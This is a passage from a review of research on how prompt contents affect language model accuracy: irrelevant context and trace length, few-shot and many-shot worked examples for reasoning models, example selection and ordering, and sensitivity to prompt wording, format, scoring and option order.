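The team also trained the fine-tuned Olmo checkpoint further on a tenth of its original data, with Shakespeare or unrelated chat turns added to most of the samples. In chats with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant history, the model then averaged 2,606 tokens of reasoning, up from 1,611 and close to the 2,869 it wrote for a problem alone. But its accuracy in those chats rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with 96.1% on the problems alone. If short traces were the main cause of the errors, restoring their length should have closed most of that gap. The shortening may be largely a symptom of some other effect that extra context has on the model.

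### Do other studies find the same thing?

Other teams have confirmed that extra material can lower a reasoning model's accuracy, but they disagree about how it affects trace length and whether shorter traces are worse.

The closest replication of the two-problem setting was published earlier. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on prompts containing several problems. R1 scored 96.2% on GSM8K whether problems appeared alone or together, but its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 81.7% for single problems to an average of 52.5% for prompts with two to five. The team capped replies at 32,000 tokens and reports that a 128,000-token limit made almost no difference. Models trained to reason concisely kept more of their accuracy, so the team attributes the drop to overthinking, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that models think too little.

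Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, tested a similar approach with R1 and OpenAI's o1 and recommend it. With 15 questions in a prompt, the models used 76% fewer reasoning tokens per question, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Words that signal self-doubt, such as "wait", also appeared much less often. Some of the gain came from avoiding replies in which a model kept rechecking a correct answer until it ran out of tokens.

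However, their baseline for R1 looks too low. They list its single-question score on MATH-500 as 42%, whereas Pan and colleagues measured 97.0%. The o1 results suggest that two columns of the R1 table are swapped, but correcting this would only raise the score to 80%. The token savings are probably real, but the accuracy gain is less certain, at least for R1.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents or unrelated chat histories from real users to prompts. GPT-OSS-120B's GPQA score fell from 78.2% to 75.3% with a random document and to 65.9% with a random chat. R1-0528's score fell from 81.6% to about 76.6% in both settings, so irrelevant text can lower the score by about 5 points even when the text contains no examples. Rodionov and colleagues found that long text did more harm than a chat, the reverse of the GPT-OSS-120B result, but they inserted different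 material.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that extra context doesn't always shorten reasoning. Longer distracting text went with slightly shorter replies, but text that resembled the question made models reason for longer while accuracy fell. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) also finds longer reasoning and lower accuracy when the question includes distracting text. Worked examples are usually chosen because they resemble the question, so they could lengthen reasoning as well as shorten it.

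### From filler to worked examples

Unlike irrelevant text, a worked example also shows the model how long a solution should be. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, tested something similar by rewriting a model's earlier reasoning partway through a task. Making the earlier reasoning more compact shortened later reasoning by a median of 20–50%, depending on the model, and barely changed the number of successful runs (from 165 to 166 of 174). Paraphrases of about the original length had almost no effect on the length of later reasoning, but successful runs fell from 68 to 59 of 69.

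This suggests that models imitate the length of earlier reasoning, which would explain why one short exchange can shorten a trace more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare can. But a compact rewrite could also drop doubts that would have prompted more checking, and Hristov leaves the mechanism open. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides other evidence that a model's earlier replies can hurt its performance. It reports that deleting them from multi-turn mathematics conversations partly restored performance, although the turns in those conversations were related.

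*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, found that longer reasoning in the few-shot examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. For harder problems, the team left examples out because they can limit how long the model reasons.

The short worked examples in older benchmarks may plausibly do harm because models imitate their brevity. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results less well, since their examples contained R1's long traces and still lowered accuracy. The length of the context could have contributed to that drop. Ge and colleagues' real examples reduced self-checking and mostly raised accuracy, but the models were probably looping in that set-up, which makes the result hard to interpret. Traces also get shorter while accuracy rises with some many-shot prompts, which contain far more examples than usual.

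Rodionov and colleagues' results make extra context a credible partial cause of the few-shot drop, especially on hard problems. But we can't tell how much of the drop it causes, because none of these studies compares worked examples with filler of the same length while measuring both reasoning traces and accuracy.

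## When examples help

The better evidence that examples help comes from tasks such as classification, where they can give the model information that the instructions leave out. On one of these tasks, R1 itself gained up to 14.5 points. In another experiment, scores on some mathematics tests rose with prompts containing 128 worked examples, which suggests that a lot of extra text doesn't always make a reasoning model worse. But that experiment had no zero-shot baseline, so we can't tell from it whether examples beat no examples.

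### Up to 128 worked examples

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four ordinary language models with four reasoning models as the number of examples grew. The ordinary models improved steadily on classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. On reasoning tasks with worked examples, their results were unstable and often got worse. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes lost accuracy with more examples.

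The reasoning models did better. R1 and QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, improved consistently on mathematics, and Chung and colleagues report the same for two Qwen3 models. These are the detailed scores for one of the Qwen3 models and for GPT-5.2, which the team added in a later experiment. The geometry and number theory problems come from MATH, and DetectiveQA consists of questions about detective novels.

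| Test and model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

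Qwen3-14B's geometry score was flat up to 64 examples and rose only with the last doubling of the number of examples, although Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' improvement on mathematics as almost continuous. GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry, and Qwen3-14B got worse on DetectiveQA.

The bigger problem is that neither the text nor the tables include a zero-shot score. Chung and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with 128 examples than with 16 for some models and tests, while DeepSeek warned, in effect, that R1 is less accurate with a few examples than with none. Both can be true. If Qwen3-14B scored 80% on geometry without examples, then 16 examples would lower its accuracy by 14 points and 128 examples would still lower it by 7.

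The missing score may well be higher than those in the table. Rodionov and colleagues measured about 95% on MATH-500 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model given no examples. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, so 76% on MATH's geometry problems is suspiciously low, even if geometry is harder than average. The scoring may be one reason. It requires an exact match with the reference answer after some clean-up, so it could reject correct answers written in a different form. More examples might then help just by showing the expected answer format. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this was the main effect of examples on strong models without reasoning training.

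### Methods or just answers?

Another experiment by Chung and colleagues helps distinguish between these explanations. They kept the question and final answer of every geometry example but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one, so almost every example had a solution to the wrong problem.

| Model and solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct solutions | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 |
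| Qwen3-8B, one solution repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, correct solutions | 66.2% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, one solution repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.6 |

The team takes the lower scores with repeated solutions as direct evidence that models absorb methods from the examples, and this may explain part of the gain. But the 8B model kept almost nine tenths of its gain when the solutions were useless, and the 14B model kept half. Most of the 8B model's gain from the extra examples must therefore have come from something else, such as the form of the answers or the range of questions.

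The team also switched off the models' reasoning. With 128 examples, this lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1% to 65.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 62.6%. Chung and colleagues infer that models need to reason to benefit from many worked examples. But they report no scores for 16 examples with reasoning off, so the drop could mean only that reasoning helps with geometry.

Qwen3-14B's geometry traces were 24% shorter with 128 examples than with 16. Chung and colleagues think the model had learned the procedures and needed less deliberation. Shorter traces alone aren't evidence of learning, since 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare also shortened them. But accuracy rose in the geometry case, so shorter traces aren't always worse.

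### Which examples, and in what order

Wang and colleagues, who found that examples hurt, chose the examples most similar to each question. Chung and colleagues tested this method of selection. For each test question, they ranked the available examples by how similar their questions were to it, then tried the most similar, the least similar and an unselected set.

On the bank queries, similar examples worked best, probably because similar queries usually have the same label. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar examples did worse than both alternatives. This held on average across five models and for the two reasoning models alone.

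Their explanation is that similar questions can need different methods. One test problem gives the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, 60 and 80, and asks for the length of one part of the longest side after a perpendicular cuts it in two. The retrieved example also involves several right-angled triangles and an unknown length, but its triangles have 60° angles, so its solution halves a length twice. Halving 80 in the test problem would give 40 instead of the correct answer, 64.

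The source of the reasoning also matters. On number theory, Qwen3-14B scored 3 to 4.5 points higher with solutions it had written itself than with the benchmark's, even though the team hadn't checked that the model's solutions were correct. Chung and colleagues argue that models follow reasoning most easily when it is in their own style. The results for Qwen3-8B were mixed. With 16 or 32 examples, it did better with solutions by the stronger 14B model than with its own, but with 128 it scored 81.2% with the 14B model's solutions and 88.5% with its own.

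The order of the examples also affected scores. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times and report that, on reasoning tasks, scores varied more between orders when there were more examples. A repeat with newly drawn examples only partly supports this. Between 16 and 128 examples, the standard deviation of number theory scores rose from 0.8 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B but fell from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B.

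To find a good order, the team proposes Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, or CDS. A separate model turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content as a point in space. An ordering of the examples is then a path through these points, and CDS looks for a path without sharp turns. The turn at example $i$, whose embedding is $e_i$, is the angle

$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

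The angle is 0° when three consecutive examples lie on a straight line and 180° when the path doubles back. Checking every order of 128 examples is impossible, so CDS treats the task like planning a delivery route. It gives each step a penalty based on its length and an estimate of the turn, then searches for a route through all the points with a low total penalty. Ideally, each example follows naturally from the last, as in a textbook.

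CDS's largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples, but this shrank to 1.5 points with a different embedding model. With 128 examples, CDS improved geometry scores by only 0.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 for Qwen3-14B. On number theory with 16 examples, it slightly lowered both models' scores.

There is better evidence that order itself matters. A deliberately jerky order that still kept related examples close together did worse than the smooth one in all 16 comparisons on mathematics, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. Order can also change the effect of adding examples. GPT-5.2's geometry score was about the same with 16 examples as with 128 in the original order, but in the CDS order it fell from 81.2% with 16 to 76.0% with 128.

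### Why the mathematics studies disagree

The studies of worked examples differ in so many ways that their results don't necessarily conflict. This table leaves out the study by Ge and colleagues because its zero-shot baseline was too weak to show whether examples help.

| Study | Examples | Chosen for similarity? | Source of the reasoning | Benchmarks | Zero-shot baseline | Result with examples |
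|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 or 3 | Yes | R1 | AIME, GPQA Diamond (very hard) | Sound | Worse |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | 3 | Yes | A Gemini model | AIME, GPQA Diamond (very hard) | Too low for one model | Mixed with whole traces |
| Cheng and colleagues | Usually 8 | Several methods | Mostly ordinary worked solutions | GSM8K, MATH (easier) | Sound after correction | Mostly no better, but no reasoning models |
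| Chung and colleagues | 16 to 128 | Not in the main tests | Supplied with the benchmarks | GSM8K, MATH, DetectiveQA (easier) | None | Often better with more examples |

Of these differences, only similarity has been tested directly on reasoning models with a clear result. It could explain part of the harm Wang and colleagues found, although they used at most three examples and Chung and colleagues used at least 16.

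The tests of who wrote the reasoning are less conclusive, because none of these studies compared R1's long traces with a benchmark's short solutions on the same reasoning model. The effect of difficulty on reasoning models is also unclear. Cheng and colleagues used both GSM8K and the harder MATH, but they tested no reasoning models. Chung and colleagues used both benchmarks without a zero-shot baseline, and Wang and colleagues' two benchmarks differ in subject as well as difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that three examples did more harm than one, while Chung and colleagues started at 16. None of these teams tested a reasoning model across the full range from zero to 128 worked examples on the same test, so accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover with more.

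### When the instructions leave the task open

Many everyday tasks are less fully specified than competition problems, which state almost everything the model has to do. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then leaves the model to pair the USA with a city. The answer could be Washington if the task is to name capitals, or New York if it is to name the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals.

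Their theory treats the task as something hidden that the model has to infer. In simplified form, the probability of a task $t$, given an instruction $I$ and $n$ examples with questions $x_k$ and answers $y_k$, is

$$p(t \mid I, \text{examples}) \propto p(t)\,p(I \mid t)\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k, y_k \mid t)$$

The instruction contributes one factor and each example adds another, so the examples eventually outweigh the instruction. Tong and colleagues prove that the instruction's influence generally shrinks exponentially as examples are added, unless the examples come with conflicting wrong instructions. Their theory isn't specific to reasoning models, but it suggests that examples should help on tasks whose instructions fit several different rules.

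Rating product reviews is such a task. Nothing in the words "positive" and "strongly positive" settles where one ends and the other begins, so a model has to learn where the people who labelled the data drew the line. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked R1 and four of its distilled models to sort Amazon reviews into five such classes:

| Model | No examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
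|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 76.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| Distilled 70B | 60.3% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Distilled 14B | 58.4% | 57.2% | 64.6% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Distilled 8B | 54.5% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 62.1% |

R1 did better with every number of examples tested than with none, so DeepSeek's statement that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance can't hold for all tasks. The two smallest models got slightly worse with five examples but improved a lot with more. A similar pattern could explain why the mathematics studies disagree.

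The exact peak at 30 examples is less reliable, because Huang and Wang drew the examples with a single random seed. The drop from 91.3% to 82.6% between 30 and 50 examples may reflect the particular reviews in the prompt. The examples contained only a label and an empty space for an explanation, so the result is compatible with the narrower claim in DeepSeek's supplement that the reasoning inside examples may hurt R1.

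Newer models show smaller gains. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four on five classification datasets. The examples improved GPT-5's results in all ten comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 gained most on detecting irony and sarcasm, where labels depend heavily on the annotators' judgement. Qwen3-8B gained up to 13.6 points on sarcasm but lost 3.0 points on sorting questions by type. Guo and colleagues treat long reasoning as a separate method, so both models probably reasoned only briefly in these comparisons.

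Predicting how people choose to travel gave less consistent results. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) reports that examples usually helped, though not always with strong reasoning models.

The comparison in *TransMode-LLM* is also biased towards examples, because it compares the best result from prompts with one to ten examples with a single zero-shot result. Even if examples made no difference, independent random errors of about 1 point in each score would put the best of ten few-shot scores about 1.5 points above the zero-shot score on average.

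### Two medical tasks

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) gave the earliest warning about examples, two months before DeepSeek's. It tested o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1, on medical exams. The team had previously used a method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score to 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medprompt combined similar examples, worked solutions written by GPT-4 and voting over several answers. On MedQA, o1-preview scored 96.0% with a simple zero-shot prompt.

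Adding five examples significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, averaged over three runs. On the other medical benchmarks, examples generally made little difference or lowered scores. Voting still helped on every benchmark, and a more detailed task description helped slightly. Nori and colleagues suggest that examples may no longer be an effective way to steer reasoning models.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. A multiple-choice exam question already makes the task clear, and a score of 96% left little room for improvement.

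Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, found a large benefit from examples on a different medical task. They planted 64 errors in 100 Chinese radiology reports, such as placing a fracture in the left hand in the findings but the right hand in the conclusion. R1 found 39 of the errors (60.9%) without examples and 54 (84.4%) with six example reports. The examples barely changed the results for xAI's Grok3.

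The zero-shot prompt already defined each type of error, so the examples must have added something beyond the definitions. They may have shown how minor a discrepancy could be and still count as an error. They may also have shown what a planted error looks like, which would be less useful in a hospital. When the team ran the few-shot prompt on 800 real reports, R1 found 117 genuine errors, but 43.5% of its alerts were false alarms. The team did not run the zero-shot prompt on those reports for comparison.

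### Unfamiliar programming languages

Examples should be especially useful in a programming language that a model has hardly seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with five deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, whose eight commands are each a single character. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but in the strange languages no model solved more than 6.2% without examples or 8.8% with three.

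Sharma and Chopra report that the examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which matches the change in the best score for each language. Averaged over all five models, the gain is only about 0.25 points. The zero-shot prompt already included the language's documentation, so the examples added little information about its rules. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. They think those examples helped because the models could build on what they had learned about Python.

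Documentation can matter more than examples when a model doesn't know the rules. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) tested models on FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very long formulas. Given 100 tasks and no documentation, none of the leading models tested wrote a single program that ran. Even with part of a syntax guide in the prompt, the best of them produced the right output on only 5.6% of the tasks that had one definite answer.

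Models no longer scored low on the strange languages once they could test their own code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run programs without limit. Without any solved examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the five languages. For Brainfuck, it often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code.

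The team then tried to pass this strategy on to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. A small library of Python helper code, with no solved problems in it, raised its score to 64. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7, apparently because it couldn't combine the pieces into working programs.

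## How wording and layout change scores

Besides adding solved examples, an evaluator can change a prompt's separators, capitalization, instruction wording and order of answer options without changing the question. In 2023, choices like these could change a model's score by more than 70 points. Some strong reasoning models now get almost the same average score with any reasonable wording, at least on a test where they score close to the maximum. But individual answers can still change, and no study described here compared how much format changes the same model's score with reasoning on and off.

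### FormatSpread

Much of this research builds on FormatSpread, a method introduced by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. It breaks a prompt format into fields, each with a label such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The method can vary the capitals in a label, the separators, the strings that join the fields, and the numbering of options. It can't replace a label with a different word. These two versions of the baker's question would count as equivalent:

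```
Question: A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31 rolls. How many are left?
Answer:

QUESTION - A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31 rolls. How many are left? || ANSWER -
```

The method then estimates the format spread across such versions. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 replies, so FormatSpread uses a search technique called Thompson sampling. For every format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 new questions, and updates that format's distribution. A format that gets 15 of its first 20 questions right will be tested again far more often than one that gets 5 right. Half the replies are used to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 replies, the estimate came within 1 point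 of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the team divided the replies evenly between formats.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 tasks, mostly classification, with one or five examples in the prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. A search over 320 formats found a median gap of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. On a task that asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would score 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

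Models agreed only weakly on which formats worked, so no format could be recommended in general. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points in another format. Good formats were also hard to find through gradual improvement. Two small changes in a row moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of cases, no more often than chance would predict.

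Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation of why such small changes matter. They compared the internal states, written $h$, that a model produces for two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the right answer $y$ is approximately bounded by

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

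The first factor measures how strongly the answer depends on the internal state, and the second measures how far apart the two states are. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 70 in later ones. A high bound doesn't mean that the answers differ, but when Liu and Chu forced the two states to match at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. All their models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

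### Paraphrases that reorder the models

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of instructions instead of their layout. They used GPT-3.5 to generate thousands of paraphrases, which they checked by hand. For their main tests, they ran up to 16 open models on 25 tasks, with about 175 to 240 valid paraphrases per task and 100 questions per paraphrase.

To find out whether the paraphrases ranked the models in the same order, they used a statistic called Kendall's $W$. It adds up each model's ranks across all the paraphrases and measures how far apart these totals are:

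$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i} (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is model $i$'s total, $\bar R$ is the average total, and $S_{\max}$ is the value of $S$ when every paraphrase gives the same ranking. $W$ is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder tasks from BBH. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%.

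The largest reversals are less reliable. On one BBH task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another, but the team had picked the two paraphrases that disagreed most. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so some of the thousands of possible pairs would disagree badly by chance. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, though, because differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

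### Is the scoring to blame?

Mizrahi and colleagues scored BBH by exact string matching, so paraphrasing a prompt could lower a score by changing how the model phrased a correct answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring like this. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and scored the results both with rigid methods and with a second language model as a judge. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without letting it write an answer. For open questions, a program extracted the model's answer and compared it with the reference. The judge decided whether a written reply meant the same as the correct answer.

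On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% with rigid scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but only 0.5 with the judge. (The paper says that scores still covered a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

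The next table shows how closely the templates agreed on the models' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column comes from a human check of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model once with each of the 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Agreement, rigid scoring | Agreement, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
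| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH result supports Hua and colleagues' argument well, because their rigid scoring recognised equivalent formulas on that test and gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Sclar and colleagues' data also support it. With exact matching, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, but only 11% did when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

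But the rankings on GPQA Diamond stayed unstable even with the judge. The table's 0.50 covers only the four open models that Hua and colleagues scored both ways. They emphasise a higher figure, 0.90, which includes three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable, because those models rank at the top with every template.

The human check is also less reassuring than the team suggests. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template. On the other 27%, the choice of template affected whether the answer was right, and on GPQA Diamond that share was nearly half. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain these changes. Hua and colleagues are right that templates barely moved most averages, but they go too far in saying that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

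Other results suggest that prompts affect accuracy even when scoring errors don't explain the difference. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored highest with a mock Latin prompt, even though the scoring program could read fewer of its answers. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions and got average scores from 36% to 54%. Each average came from three runs and had a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would put the highest and lowest averages about 10 points apart. The prompts probably did affect scores, but by less than the 18-point range suggests.

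### The order of the options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question tests the effect of position without changing any words. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model chose A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three, it gave "heat" a probability of 32–44% and option A the rest.

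This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's 2023 explanation that option order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top choices. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that a model's flip rate correlates with its accuracy and uncertainty across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks. The flip rate is the share of questions on which reordering the options changes which one the model chooses.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested an extreme case by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions. The model chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7%, so its accuracy was 12.2% when the right answer was in position A and 65.0% when it was in position D. A strong model can have a large preference for one position that hardly affects its score as long as it knows the answers.

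Replacing multiple-choice options with an open question is a much bigger change. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, models that scored above 94% on multiple choice could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text. Recognising a painter's name in a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models, so the drop mostly reflects a difference between two tasks and shouldn't count towards format spread.

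### Synonyms, typos and technical terms

Three studies from 2026 tested changes in wording, with different results. The largest, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding and creative writing. A Gemini model rewrote each one ten times, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites paraphrased the instruction, added irrelevant background, changed the tone, made the request vaguer or introduced typos. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

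Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable ones. The fitted line was

$$\text{mean score} = 93.6 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

and it explained 70% of the variation in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of the relationship is built into the arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 95 and one scores 40, the mean falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. One bad rewrite moves both numbers. The rewrites also didn't all preserve the task, since adding "roughly" to a request changes what counts as a good answer.

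The team then looked for words that were especially common in the instructions with high and stable scores, and found technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". These instructions set different tasks, though, so the words may just be more common in the kinds of task that Qwen-plus does well. A follow-up provides better evidence. In it, a program added such wording to other prompts and reduced the variability of scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. But "validate function parameters" also gives the model more information than "check the inputs", so the improvement isn't purely stylistic.

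In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested older general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and specialised medical models on medical exam questions from the MedMCQA benchmark. A program replaced medical terms with synonyms or rearranged the sentences. Alkaeed reports that the models generally handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed a smoker's chronic lung disease from the original description. It gave the same diagnosis with synonyms, though it mislabelled the fields of its output, but gave the wrong one when the sentences were rearranged.

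Some of the substitutions weren't equivalent, however. One replaces "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Alkaeed's review cites one study in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%, and another in which distracting sentences lowered LLaMA-2-7B's by 20% and a Mistral model's by 38%.

Li, Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect from careful paraphrasing in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), although they measured a preference, not accuracy. Each prompt describes a situation, such as a healthy dog standing in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in, and asks which to deal with first. A Gemini model paraphrased all 285 prompts, and 262 paraphrases remained after two other models rejected any that changed the meaning or read unnaturally.

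The team tested four models on these, using the lowest reasoning setting for the three that had one. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the person or animal first in 14.7% of its replies to the original prompts and 11.7% of its replies to the paraphrases. Kimi K3 did so in 16.7% and 15.7%. None of the shifts was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out fairly large ones. For Jev 1.13, a model built for making decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the shift ran from a 22-point drop to a 10-point rise. Each prompt also had only one paraphrase, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

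### Reasoning models

The best direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, who tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a method to follow, and a third demanded only a letter. Ku also ran the first prompt with the options shuffled. These are six of the models:

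| Model | Simple | Expert | Letter only | Shuffled | Questions whose result changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 25.0% |

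No model's average moved by more than 1.5 points. Random shuffling alone can't reveal a preference for one letter, because the right answers are spread over all the letters before and after the shuffle. But Ku also found that the models chose the five letters about equally often.

A model that gets 98% right has little room to vary, so these results are limited evidence about harder tests. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study that tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The strongest models here score above that range, but QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model fall within it, and their averages were just as stable.

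The distilled models' results changed on at least a quarter of the questions after the options were shuffled, but the new order may have caused little of this change. When Ku gave the distilled Qwen model the same prompt five times, it chose the same answer every time on only 35% of questions. Noise also explains an apparent format effect on a newer test with 77 questions. The distilled Llama model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts on that test, a spread of 17 points, compared with 1.5 points on the larger set.

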